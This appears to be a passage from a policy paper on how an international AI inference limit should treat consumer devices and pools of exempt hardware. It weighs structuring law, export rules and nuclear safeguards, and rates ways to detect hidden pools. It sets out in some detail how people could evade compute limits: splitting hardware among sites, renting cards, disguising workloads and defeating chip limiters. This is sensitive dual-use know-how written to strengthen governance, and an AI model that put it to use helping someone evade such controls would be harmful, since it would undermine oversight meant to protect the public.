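The table applies all five links to installations that an inference limit would have to deal with. The laptops are assumed to perform 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second each, and the cars to have NVIDIA's current car computer. "If summed" means the installation exceeds 25 Gbit/s only when all its connections are added together.

| Installation | H100-equivalents | Same place | Over 25 Gbit/s | Common owner | Common controller | Common workload |
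|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming café with 100 RTX 4090s | 33 | yes | if summed | yes | yes | no |
| University laboratory with three eight-H100 servers | 24 | yes | yes | yes | yes | sometimes |
| Company with 10,000 laptops | about 200 | partly | if summed | yes | yes | no |
| Car maker with one million cars | about 250,000 | no | if summed | no | yes | if it uses them for outside requests |
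| 1,000 volunteers with an RTX 5090 each | 424 | no | if summed | no | no | yes |

MIRI's wording covers a gaming café because its graphics cards are in one place. The government would have to list the cards in a register, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Moving a card would require 14 days' notice and approval. A broken card would count as a working one until the treaty's technical body certified its destruction, and the café could not sell it for parts without permission. Scher and colleagues suggest that owners of small clusters could move their chips to a larger data center and use them remotely, but a café's customers come to use its machines in person.

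These duties are too heavy for a café whose cards run games in the evening. But at 30 tokens per second each, the cards could generate 86 million tokens in an eight-hour night, even if each served only one request at a time. The redraft should exempt consumer devices that customers use in person, provided the owner declares how many there are and allows no remote use. It should also count all of an owner's branches together. A chain of 50 cafés with 40 cards each has about 670 H100-equivalents, twenty times as many as the single large café, but the present wording doesn't cover it because no branch exceeds MIRI's threshold.

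The apartment block needs a different correction. Consumer devices at one address should count together only if the same person controls them.

MIRI's wording covers a university laboratory with three servers of eight H100s each. It should, because those servers can run the best open-weight models for many users, and researchers can easily work with them remotely if the servers have to move. With two servers, the laboratory would be exempt, because the draft covers only clusters "greater than" 16 H100s. A third server would bring all of them under the rules, even if it belonged to another department.

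Servers at one address should count together regardless of ownership. If each owner counted separately, a hundred front companies could each keep 16 H100s in the same hall. Student laptops and gaming cards should not be counted with the servers, but a campus network faster than 25 Gbit/s could connect them to the servers and make the whole university one cluster under the connection test. The redraft should apply that test only to servers and other devices above the per-device performance limit.

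A company's 10,000 laptops, if each has the MacBook Pro's memory bandwidth, can together read their memory as fast as about 460 H100s. MIRI's draft does not clearly exclude these laptops, because its definition of an AI chip lists NPUs, the small AI processors in most new laptops and phones. If their shared memory counts, the draft would cover even a small office.

A common-owner test would wrongly count a company's laptops as one installation even when each laptop serves only the employee who carries it. The redraft should leave out devices that a company issues to individual people and that serve only those people. If the company uses its management software to run a pooled job at night, all the laptops in that job should count from the first night. Large employers could sign a yearly declaration that they do not run such jobs. A false declaration would be an offense in itself, so prosecutors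 would not have to measure how much work the laptops did.

MIRI's wording does not cover a car maker's fleet on the road, because drivers own the cars and the cars connect over mobile networks. But it may cover cars in a parking lot. Each car's computer has 64 GB of memory, so 21 parked cars together exceed 1,280 GB if shared memory counts.

The redraft should group devices by who controls them instead of where they are, and apply the rule in two stages. First, a company that can install software on a large fleet of devices, such as cars, would declare the fleet and let inspectors check the updates it sends. Second, the devices would count toward the limit once the company installed software that lets them answer outside requests, even if it had not started using that software. This would stop a company from preparing a fleet in secret and calling it exempt until the fleet was put to use.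 Makers of phones and operating systems would have to make the same declaration, but there are few of them, and their devices would not count unless they installed such software.

Only the workload test covers the volunteer network, and only if separate requests count as working together. Even then, MIRI's remedy would not work, because a government cannot move the devices in a thousand homes into a declared facility. Whether the network should count depends on who uses it. A thousand volunteers sharing it equally would each have the use of less than half an H100, but one person sending all the requests would have the use of 424 H100-equivalents and should be subject to the limit.

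The redrafted rule should therefore assign pooled capacity to the people whose requests it serves, and require whoever distributes the requests or pays the volunteers to keep a record of those requests. Some networks have no such intermediary, because the software lets volunteers find each other and accept anonymous requests. No wording of the rule can identify the person responsible in these networks. A government could restrict the software or accept that these networks will escape the limits.

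### Splitting on purpose

US financial law links separate cash transactions by the purpose of the person making them. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and section 5324 of Title 31 of the US Code makes it a crime to structure transactions to evade those reports. Treasury regulations define structuring to include dividing a sum among several banks or several days, alone or with helpers, even if no single deposit exceeds $10,000. Banks must also add together cash deposits they know one person has made, or had others make, on the same business day.

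An inference limit could include the same offense. Devices would count together if someone divided them among places, owners or accounts to stay below the threshold. Unlike MIRI's clause, this rule would bind individuals, and it would apply to someone who had scattered the devices from the beginning.

Purpose is difficult to prove, but lowering the standard of proof can hurt honest people. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year. The Internal Revenue Service later seized money from small businesses that had repeatedly deposited legally earned cash in amounts below $10,000. In 2019, Congress limited such seizures to money that came from an illegal source or was deposited in a way meant to conceal another crime. A school that buys ten gaming cards a year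 because its budget allows no more would look much like an evader. A treaty should therefore require evidence of pooling as well as a pattern of small purchases, and should let owners register before they face any penalty.

Banks also record every cash deposit and have to report suspicious ones, but no one monitors gaming graphics cards in a comparable way after a shop sells them.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, apply the idea to training. They define compute structuring as splitting or modifying computing work to avoid regulation, and describe three forms:

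- A developer divides a training run into consecutive jobs, each below the reporting threshold, and passes the partly trained weights from one to the next.
- A developer runs parts of the job at the same time under several cloud accounts, which periodically exchange updates.
- A developer disguises the job, for instance by adding false internet traffic so that training looks like inference, or by making it resemble a weather simulation.

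Splitting work into consecutive jobs evades a limit on total computation, such as a training threshold, but not a limit on speed or on how much hardware someone holds. The main danger for an inference limit is that someone splits the work into parts and runs them at the same time. Disguise is also a concern, and a person hiding inference would want it to look like gaming or graphics work.

Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible, but they assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training. These companies would verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to each other or to a central body, which doesn't help with cards that people own. Seferis and Fist also consider the method successful if it stretches a training run that would normally take about 100 days to three years or more, because the rest of the field will have advanced by then.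 Slowing inference protects much less, because inference produces useful output from the first minute.

### Allowances for each buyer of chips

The United States has tried to write an exemption that counts each buyer's chips together. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with an exception for small orders. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the text, gives the allowance as 26.9 million TPP per buyer per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. Buyers in China and other countries under a US arms embargo could not have used the exception.

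To keep buyers from avoiding the limit by splitting orders, the text counted shipments from all exporters together, however many intermediaries handled them, and defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company. The buyer had to certify that it had not used up its allowance, and notify BIS once it had. Exporters had to send BIS a copy of the certificate and give advance notice of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s.

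Some gaps remained. The allowance limited each year's purchases, not a buyer's total holdings, so a company could accumulate 8,500 H100s in five years. An owner with headquarters in the United States or one of 18 partners could count the chips against the allowance of whichever company would operate them. This tied the count more closely to the actual user, but it also let one owner hold chips under several operators' allowances. Any number of buyers in a country could use the exception. Most countries had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, about 50,000 H100s, but only licensed chips counted toward it. Ten buyers using their full allowances for three years would have imported slightly more than another 50,000 H100s.

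An inference limit should copy the export rule's parent-company test and its method of adding up purchases from all sellers, but count the total held instead of annual purchases. There is no evidence of how well even those parts work. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which formally repealed the export rule, states that the rule was never enforced. The rule also covered expensive chips that a few exporters sold to identifiable companies, whereas shops sell gaming cards to anyone.

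A US draft from 2026, since withdrawn, would have created a tier for fewer than 1,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. At the rating of the DGX Station desktop, which contains one GB300, that is about 2,500 H100-equivalents, or about 1.5 times the 2025 allowance. Naming a product makes the tier easy to understand, but NVIDIA uses the name "GB300" for both a desktop module with one graphics chip and a server module with two. Unless the rule specifies which module counts, the same number of "GB300s" can represent twice the capacity. The draft never took effect, so it provides little evidence of whether such a tier would work. Both allowances are thresholds for trade, and each is more than 100 times MIRI's limit of 16 for exempt devices.

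The November 2026 rule on remote access, which replaced the 2025 framework, adds up computing power by user, even across linked data centers. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarizes the definition of linked data centers as those networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If all three conditions are required, two sites that divide requests but keep separate data, a natural arrangement for inference, may not count as linked. The firm advises companies with several sites to assess whether BIS might add them together, and whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

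The rule usefully counts computing power provided "to or for" a company, directly or indirectly, so it would cover someone who uses a volunteer network without owning any of it. BIS also says explicitly that its concern includes running advanced models as well as training them. The rule continues to apply to American chips after someone builds them into a foreign product, which would be a useful precedent for computers inside cars and robots. But the rule depends on what the parties know. Data centers have contracts with named customers, while volunteers may not know whose questions their cards are processing.

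### A ceiling for a whole country

Nuclear safeguards, the inspections and accounts used to check whether countries divert nuclear material to weapons, apply exemption limits to each country's total. Under the model agreement that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published in 1972, a government may ask the agency to exempt small amounts of material, but the total exempt in the country may never exceed fixed limits, one of which is a kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined. A country therefore cannot exempt more material by dividing it among a hundred laboratories.

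The agreement weights different materials to produce one total. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts as its weight times its enrichment, and uranium with lower enrichment, down to the natural level, counts as

weight × 5 × enrichment²

so ten kilograms at 10 percent count as half a kilogram. A rating for devices could convert phones, cars and gaming cards into H100-equivalents in much the same way. The agreement also provides for safeguards to resume if anyone stores or processes exempt material together with safeguarded material. Likewise, a gaming card should lose its exemption when someone installs it in a declared data center.

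The level of the IAEA's ceiling would not work for computing devices. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, and a country's total exemption is an eighth of that. Exempt computing devices already exceed any comparable limit. A million RTX 5090s have the computing power of about 424,000 H100s, more than four times Aguirre's cap for a single system. A national ceiling could restrict growth in the number of exempt devices but could not keep the total below what one determined government might misuse.

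The IAEA also learned that an exemption can become hard to check when it covers reporting and inspection. From the 1970s, the agency's small quantities protocol suspended most of both in countries whose nuclear material was below the exempt amounts and not in a nuclear facility. In 2005 the agency's board decided that this was a weakness because inspectors had little way to confirm that a country still qualified. The revised protocol requires an initial report of all nuclear material and early notice of any plan to build a nuclear facility, and it restores the agency's right to inspect. Countries that have a facility or plan to build one cannot use the revised protocol.

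For exempt devices, the equivalent would be a report from each government on total sales and large fleets, and a right to investigate a suspicious pool. Both should be in the first version of a treaty, because countries with the old nuclear protocol had to agree individually to the change, and some still had the original text more than a decade later. However, the IAEA deals with governments, and most of those that signed the protocol have very little material to count. Individual owners of phones and laptops could not file such reports, so governments, manufacturers and large operators would have to file them.

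### The end of the $800 import exemption

The United States used to admit goods free of duty if they were worth no more than $800. As written, Section 321 of the Tariff Act applied this limit to the total value of everything one person imported in a day, and it denied the exemption to anyone who split a single order into separate shipments to qualify.

Online retailers found a lawful way around both. They sent each customer's order directly from abroad instead of importing goods in bulk and paying duty. Every customer was a different importer with a separate order, so there was nothing to add together. According to US government figures, exempt shipments grew from 134 million in 2015 to more than 1.36 billion in 2024. President Trump ended the exemption for goods from China and Hong Kong in May 2025 and suspended it for all other countries that August. By then, Congress had also voted to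 repeal the exemption's legal basis from July 2027.

An app developer that runs its models on customers' phones would be in the same position as those retailers. Each phone has its own owner and processes its own requests, so a rule against deliberate splitting would not apply, even though the company might be directing ten million devices. This is a strong reason to count devices by who controls them and whose requests they serve, rather than rely on ownership or proof of evasion.

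The import exemption could be ended because every parcel still crossed a border and had a carrier that could collect the duty. Requests to a phone or gaming card don't have to pass through a checkpoint like this, and the devices are already in people's homes. If use of a device exemption grew tenfold, a government could stop new sales, but repealing the exemption alone would not bring existing devices under the limit.

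## Finding and preventing large pools of exempt devices

A government that exempts phones and gaming cards gives up inspecting them, but it can still look for other signs of a large pool, such as bulk purchases, rental payments, electricity use and tips from aggrieved former employees. Most research on these signs concerns secret training runs, which keep many chips working together for months. Devices in a pool used for inference can work more independently and finish sooner, so methods that would expose a training run may miss the pool.

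### Rahman's ratings of countermeasures

Rahman rates six measures for countering a developer who trains a model across many small, unregistered sites. The ratings are based on judgment rather than measurement. The table's last column adapts them to gaming cards that answer separate requests.

| Countermeasure | Against non-states | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended | Against a pool used for inference |
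|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet bandwidth | high | low | extreme | no | almost useless |
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | very low | very low | medium | no | almost useless |
| Chip register with location checks | high | medium | low | yes | covers registered chips only |
| Whistleblower programs | high | low | very low | yes | weaker, because the pool needs fewer staff |
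| Memory limit of 1,280 GB per site | medium | medium | low | yes | depends on whether gaming cards count |
| Challenge inspections | medium | medium | low | yes | similar, once someone suspects a site |

Bandwidth caps rate highly against non-state actors because slow connections make scattered training very expensive. But Rahman rejects them because internet providers have too many customers to audit, and someone who has put hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips at a site can easily pay for a faster line. A cap low enough to matter would also cripple home internet service. Even a severe cap would do little to limit inference, because a 10 Mbps line can carry the text generated by about 500 gaming cards.

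Traffic monitoring is a poor way to find large pools of exempt devices because nearly all internet traffic is encrypted, so monitors can see only its volume and route. Training spread across sites can work with less than 40 Mbps per site, and its operators can disguise their traffic by adding pauses, varying the speed or sending data through intermediaries, without slowing the chips. Inference is even harder to detect because 250 gaming cards send about as much data as one high-definition video stream.

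### Sales records and audits of distributors

Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors could ask distributors to document that a random sample of their graphics cards went to ordinary consumers. Suppose a country's shops sell a million high-end gaming cards a year, and 5,400 of them, enough to match 1,000 H100s, end up in one pool. A check of 500 random sales would have a 93 percent chance of including at least one of the pool's cards, but the inspectors would have to recognize it from the paperwork. They would probably catch a wholesaler that had invented its customers, but not a buyer who had paid 500 people to buy eleven cards each under their real names.

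If shops recorded each gaming card's serial number with the payment, inspectors who found one suspicious site could trace its cards to the shops that sold them, then find other cards the same people bought. The shops could keep these records themselves and release them only for a specific investigation, so the government would not need a national list of everyone who owns a gaming card.

Investigators have used records in this way to trace smuggled data-center chips. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to identify three likely routes by which restricted NVIDIA chips reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Kondi works for C4ADS, a nonprofit research group, so reconstructing part of the trade doesn't require police powers.

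But Kondi found these routes only after chips had passed through them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each matched an H100, the chips together would have 4.5 times the capacity that Aguirre would allow a single AI system. Gaming cards are cheaper than these chips and are sold through many more shops, so sales records would probably reveal a smaller share of diverted cards.

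### Registers of larger chips

Chips above a per-device performance limit are few enough to register one by one. Rahman expects a register to work especially well against scattered training, because scattering wastes capacity, so the evader needs more chips. Running inference on separate devices wastes little capacity, so a register would lack that advantage against inference. It would still record the small servers that can run the best open-weight models.

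Aarne and Petrie would begin with a census of existing chips based on the makers' records. Inspectors would then visit random sites to check that the registered owner still had each chip and had not added it to a powerful unregistered cluster. Because a register costs little to run, they favor a fairly low threshold for data-center chips, which would make it easier to tighten oversight later.

Rahman's high rating for registers assumes that chips' locations can also be verified. In the leading proposal, a server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. This can show that a chip has left the country, but not that forty chips are in the same garage. Rahman expects authorities to be able to use chips' reported locations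 to track down a scattered network, but this method alone would be too coarse for that. Most chips now in use also lack the firmware for it.

### Duties on firms that rent out pooled devices

An evader may rent cards instead of buying them. Marketplaces that rent out idle gaming cards on their owners' behalf already know who pays and how many cards each customer uses. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and judges that rules requiring providers to identify their customers are feasible in the near term. A provider could add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approached a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

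Chip-hours are the right unit for a limit on training, which caps total computation. For an inference limit, the firm would have to report how many cards a customer uses at the same time, because 1,000 cards for one hour and one card for 1,000 hours both come to 1,000 chip-hours. Ansari also warns that a customer can divide the work among several providers, so the firms would have to report to a body that combines their figures. A drafter could set the reporting level at half the capacity that MIRI's draft exempts. That would be 8 H100-equivalents, or 37 RTX 5090s, far more than a hobbyist usually rents.

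Some volunteer networks are not run by a firm, but they have to let strangers join, so an inspector can join too. Someone who contributes ten cards to a network of 10,000 would receive about one request in a thousand. If the network answers a million requests a day, the inspector could read 1,000 of them, enough to learn what kind of work the pool does. The requests might not reveal who sent them. Many would also come from innocent people, so a treaty should require the same approval for these inspections as for other undercover work.

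### Electricity, whistleblowers and inspections

Utilities already meter large sites, so Ansari considers power monitoring ready for use as a coarse test. Training BLOOM, an open model that volunteers later ran on their own graphics cards, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, as much as 260 RTX 5090s at full power. But power readings can't show whether a site is running AI or a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often this kind of monitoring raises false alarms.

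In one hall, 5,400 gaming cards would draw up to 3.1 megawatts, and few businesses ask for a connection that large. If the owner divided the cards among 72 sites, each site would draw 43 kilowatts, a normal load for a small business. A single card running day and night adds about 14 kilowatt-hours a day to a household's consumption, roughly what an electric car uses to drive 45 miles.

The law also protects homes from this kind of monitoring. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), a case about lamps for growing marijuana, the US Supreme Court ruled that police need a warrant to point a heat camera at a house. In 2018, a federal appeals court held that a city utility was conducting a search when it collected readings from home meters every 15 minutes, but that the search was reasonable because the city was not trying to prosecute anyone. American inspectors could probably screen the bills of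 commercial sites, but would need a judge's approval to investigate a home.

Rahman considers whistleblower programs promising because a scattered training run needs many people to buy, install and repair equipment at hundreds of sites, and any of them could report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which has passed the Senate, would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. If the penalty for an illegal pool equaled the $27 million price of its cards, a 10 to 30 percent reward would be $2.7 million to $8.1 million. Rahman considers these programs weak against states, because one country's program cannot easily reach insiders in another country's secret project.

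A pool used for inference would have fewer potential informants than one used for training, because it could run with fewer repairs. Rahman reports that Meta had about one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours while training its Llama 3.1 model. At that rate, a pool of 5,400 cards would have a failure about every nine hours. One failure can interrupt a whole training run, but a pool that answers separate requests loses only the card that failed. The owner could leave every failed card unrepaired and still have about 84 percent of the pool after a year, so one small crew could set up the sites and rarely return.

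Challenge inspections are visits at short notice to places that one country suspects. Rahman cites as a precedent the inspections that the United States and Russia made of each other's nuclear forces under the New START treaty. Each side could make up to 18 visits a year, but these were to bases that both governments had already declared, and they stopped in March 2020. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer parallel because it lets any member demand an inspection of an undeclared site. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years, probably because a mistaken accusation would have been embarrassing. A treaty on inference should therefore include a quota of routine random visits to commercial sites, so that no government has to make an accusation to start one.

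An inspector at a suspected site would only need to count the devices, note their serial numbers and find out who pays for the electricity and internet connection, without opening any files. Rahman recommends visiting all suspected sites at the same time, because modern methods of training across scattered sites can continue after some sites are lost. Pools used for inference are even more resilient.

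### The chance of finding at least one site

Large pools have many sites, and each is an opportunity for someone to notice. If a pool has k sites, each with the same independent chance p of a report, the chance that at least one comes to light is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Aarne and Petrie use this formula for sampling chips, although a footnote mislabels the result as the chance of finding none.

One of Rahman's simulated runs matches the training computation of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with 625 sites of 50 A100s each, at a cost of $441 million. If each site has a 0.5 percent chance of being reported, the chance that at least one is reported is 1 − 0.995^625, or about 96 percent. The 0.5 percent figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real chance.

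An inference pool can be much smaller. The next table applies the same 0.5 percent to the 5,400 gaming cards that match 1,000 H100s. It assumes the owner puts as many cards at each site as the rules allow without registration.

| Limit for each site, equal to 16 H100s | RTX 5090s per site | Sites | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 75 | 72 | 30% |
| Operations and accelerator memory, including gaming cards' memory | 40 | 135 | 49% |
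| Operations and memory bandwidth | 29 | 187 | 61% |

A stricter limit per site thus makes a pool easier to find as well as more expensive. For inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of getting at least one report from 72 sites, each site would need a 4 percent chance of being reported, eight times the assumed figure.

These figures are optimistic because reports are unlikely to be independent. Suppose there is an even chance that a government is protecting the pool, in which case nobody reports anything, and that otherwise each site has a 1 percent chance of being reported. The average chance per site is still 0.5 percent, but the chance of finding any of the 625 sites falls from 96 percent to 50 percent. If instead 25 crews run 25 sites each, and each crew has a 0.5 percent chance that a member reveals all of its sites, the chance of finding any site is only 12 percent.

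The chance of discovery also depends on how long a pool runs. If each site has a 0.5 percent chance of being reported in a year, a pool with 625 sites that runs for one month has a 23 percent chance of being discovered. A training run that inspectors interrupt after a month has produced only a partly trained model, but an inference pool may have finished its work by then.

Finding one site would also not be enough to shut down the pool. On average, inspectors would receive reports on about three of the 625 sites, so the owner would keep more than 99 percent of the capacity unless those sites led inspectors to the others. Inspectors would also have to spend time checking false reports. If the country has a million small businesses with computer rooms and people wrongly report one in 10,000, there would be 100 false reports in addition to the three or so true ones.

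The formula does not apply to a pool of volunteers' own computers. A neighbor who sees a gaming card in someone's home has nothing unlawful to report, so p is zero in every home. Only the person who recruits the volunteers, pays them or sends the requests could be breaking the law, which gives one chance of detection through a report instead of thousands. But large volunteer pools have to advertise, which makes them easier to find than a secret stockpile of the same size.

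### Aarne and Petrie's case for exempting gaming cards

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the best gaming cards are not dramatically weaker than data-center chips and may offer more computing power for the money. They still think a treaty could probably exempt them if governments make reasonable efforts to limit the cards' usefulness for large-scale computing and to stop any one actor from stockpiling them.

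Aarne and Petrie expect states and large companies to mostly comply, because intelligence agencies and data-center inspectors would soon notice if either used consumer cards on a large scale. They also doubt that enough cards exist for a stockpile to matter, and point out that a buyer becomes more conspicuous as its share of the market grows. They think the remaining users, criminals and terrorists with small numbers of cards, would pose little threat because such groups could not obtain the weights of powerful models.

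The point about numbers holds for very large pools. At 5,400 gaming cards per 1,000 H100s, matching Aguirre's cap for a single system would take about 540,000 cards, more than half of a market of a million a year. The point is weaker at the level where Aguirre's scheme would start to require permission. Reaching that level would take 5,400 cards, about half a percent of the same market, which would not make a distributor suspicious. Data-center inspections would also miss cards kept elsewhere, and an owner serving separate requests has little reason to bring the cards together.

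The argument about weights depends on what developers publish. If treaty members secured the strongest weights and stopped publishing new ones, a small pool of exempt devices would be limited to the open-weight models already in circulation, much as Aarne and Petrie assume. If members kept publishing weights, the models available to the pool would improve with every release.

Aarne and Petrie also argue that restricting new cards would do little good even if small pools proved dangerous, because nobody could recall the cards already sold. This is persuasive for the first few years, but later the old cards would wear out and fall behind newer ones. A restriction that starts today would therefore have almost no effect next year but might have a large one in the 2030s.

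This argument supports exempting individual owners, but it does not show that governments could detect a stockpile of a few thousand cards, which is enough for a substantial inference pool.

### Hardware that limits how devices work together

Governments could also require makers to build chips that are harder to pool. In 2024 researchers at RAND, a US research institute, proposed a "fixed set", a small group of chips that communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with chips outside the group. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that could prove how they are connected, which matters because training a leading model depends on fast links.

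In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested a limit of this kind on two servers with two A100s each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while text generation sent about 10 kilobytes per second and image generation peaked at 700 kilobytes per second. A limit of 1 megabyte per second would therefore have made training impractically slow but allowed all the inference they tried, except for the initial loading of the model. Letting each server train alone for 500 steps before exchanging results cut total traffic by a factor of about 100, but the bursts still exceeded the limit. The test was small, and the software ran on machines whose owner could have falsified the readings.

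Sarbakysh and Moskvin wanted to block training while leaving inference alone, which is nearly the reverse of what an inference limit needs. A limit on links would not affect separate copies of a model, which need no link, and even a model split among several devices could run within it. At 13 kilobytes per token, 1 megabyte per second is enough for 77 tokens per second from a model with 30 billion weights. Three RTX 5090s that take turns would slow to that rate from about 560 tokens per second but would still be usable. A limit on links would be more effective against devices that work on every layer together, because they exchange data many times for each token.

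Operating licenses would go further by making a chip stop working, or slow down, unless its owner regularly renewed a digital license. Ansari describes a design that scatters 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about half a percent of an H100's transistors. Each block would keep an allowance that shrinks as the chip does calculations of any kind, so the design could limit inference directly.

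On a gaming card, however, the allowance would have to be large enough for games. If it covered four hours of heavy use a day, an owner could use those hours for inference. A pool would then need six times as many cards to run around the clock, or about 32,000 instead of 5,400. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with full metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. Pools could avoid metering until then, and for as long as older cards remained in use.

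### Closed designs and chips that cannot train

Aarne and Petrie suggest encouraging makers to sell more devices that, like game consoles, run only approved software. A small tax on general-purpose devices, or on those with fast network connections, might be enough to do this. This would make little difference to people who only want to play games.

Sony's PlayStation 3 shows how long such a restriction might last. Sony originally let owners install Linux, which the US Air Force relied on to link its consoles into a supercomputer. Sony removed the feature with a software update in April 2010, and by January 2011 hackers had published a key that let them run their own programs. The restriction on Microsoft's Xbox One lasted about ten years. A closed design can therefore keep most owners from joining a pool, but the drafter cannot know in advance for how long.

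It also leaves the maker in control of every device. Sony has sold more than 80 million PlayStation 5s, each with 16 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 448 gigabytes per second. Together they can read memory as fast as more than 10 million H100s. If Sony, or a government that could give it orders, sent out an update containing a language model, the consoles would become a large pool, just as Tesla's cars could. Makers of closed devices need the same duty to declare software updates.

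In Plan A, the AI Futures Project considers changing consumer chips so that they cannot train AI. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the project estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could gather in secret today. Redesigned chips, a tax or both would be needed only if production of consumer hardware grew much faster than expected.

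A chip that could not train models could probably still run them. Training needs far more memory and communication than inference, so a designer can make training impractical by limiting memory or links and still leave a chip that generates text well. Preventing inference too would require limiting memory or bandwidth so severely that large models did not fit or ran very slowly, or adding a control that recognized and blocked them.

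Alexander's essay does not separate these two goals. It describes the redesigned chips as ones that "couldn't train AI" in one place and as "non-AI-capable" in another. Owners would lose much if their chips could do no AI work. Phones use small models to transcribe speech and improve photographs, and gaming cards use them to sharpen images and add frames. These models rely on matrix multiplication, as do language models and much of ordinary graphics.

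### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA has already tried to sell graphics cards that were good for games but bad for mining Ethereum. In February 2021, gamers could hardly find graphics cards because miners were buying them. NVIDIA released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that recognized Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. The company said that the driver, the chip and the card's firmware checked each other so that nobody could remove the limiter.

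The limiter first failed within three weeks, when NVIDIA accidentally published a test driver without it. The company added limiters to more of its cards in May 2021. By August, mining software could recover about 70 percent of the full speed. In May 2022, a little over 14 months after the limiter was introduced, a mining company released a program that restored all of it. Ethereum ended mining that September, which left the limiter without a purpose.

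Recognizing a language model would be harder than recognizing Ethereum mining, which was one fixed calculation with a distinctive way of reading memory. Programmers can rewrite inference software in many ways and mix it with other work. A treaty could make it a crime to distribute software that removes a limiter, which would stop many hobbyists, but a government or a criminal with 5,400 cards would need only one working copy. A limiter that halved the cards' speed, as NVIDIA's did, would only double the number of cards needed, even if nobody could remove it.

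### Privacy and owners' control of their machines

The strongest objections to these measures come from people who build and maintain their own computers. They worry about their powerful home workstations, which may contain affordable second-hand server parts, though they do not expect anyone to confiscate their phones. They also object to any chip that restricts what its owner can run, whatever the reason. Some choose their graphics cards and operating systems to avoid such restrictions, and consider the mining limiter one example. They believe computing is already moving from machines people own to services they rent, and that chip controls would speed this up.

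Some people would accept controls on hardware too powerful for an ordinary home, as long as the boundary rose as technology improved. One version would exempt any hardware that can run from a normal American wall socket. A 15-ampere circuit safely supplies about 1,440 watts continuously, enough for two RTX 5090s. This test is easy to understand, but it would exempt more computing power each time chips became more efficient.

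A broader objection is that enforcing limits on chips would mean monitoring too many people. A government can control uranium without monitoring everyone who uses electricity, because the dangerous material stays in a few places. Chips are useful for almost everything, and nobody has found a way to block only the dangerous uses while keeping the rest private. Critics who make this argument add that whoever controls the world's computing power could use it to stay in office permanently, which they consider a serious danger at a time when many democracies are weakening.

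Alexander replies that the proposed rules resemble those for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, which annoys doctors and patients but has not created a police state. There are even fewer chip factories, and larger companies own them. Alexander expects the rules to make the chip industry one of the more heavily regulated in the United States, with little effect on anyone else. People already accept much closer surveillance. Banks can see where their customers make even small purchases, and in early 2026 OpenAI disclosed that about a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police about a user who later killed eight people.

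This is a good answer for data centers, where Plan A's main controls apply. It is less helpful for exempt devices, because factory inspectors can't see what happens to a card after a shop sells it. The comparison with medicines also suggests an uncomfortable solution, which is to keep a list of everyone who owns a gaming card. Alexander mentions that pharmacies enter each sale of a controlled drug in a database that every doctor in the state can read, and this list would be the equivalent.

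Alexander also assures readers that consumer chips wouldn't need taxes or limits if makers redesigned them so that they couldn't train AI. But owners who object to chips that restrict them would see the redesign itself as the harm. Alexander doesn't discuss whether governments would need to stop such chips from running models, which is the question an inference limit would raise. And people who already dislike surveillance by banks and AI companies won't see that surveillance as a reason to accept more.

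Chip licenses and software that blocks models would affect every owner, including those who never join a pool. Regulators could instead require shops to keep records of serial numbers, require rental firms to file reports that leave out what customers type, and visit commercial sites, all without affecting how anyone uses a computer at home. A drafter who wants the exemption to keep its public support should therefore use these records and visits first, and accept that some small pools will escape them.

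## Choosing the threshold and revising it

If some pools of exempt devices will escape notice, a drafter must decide how large a pool the agreement can tolerate and derive a limit for each device or site from that. The calculation is short, but one of its inputs, the chance that someone reports a hidden site, is not known to within a factor of ten.

### How much hidden capacity an agreement can tolerate

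Plan A can tolerate a good deal of hidden computing power. In *Introducing Plan A*, the planners assume, as a worst case, that a government has hidden the 1.5 percent of existing chips that inspectors could not find and is training military AI on them. They calculate that such a project would still need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project progresses slowly because everyone else has hundreds of times as much computing power. The project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029.

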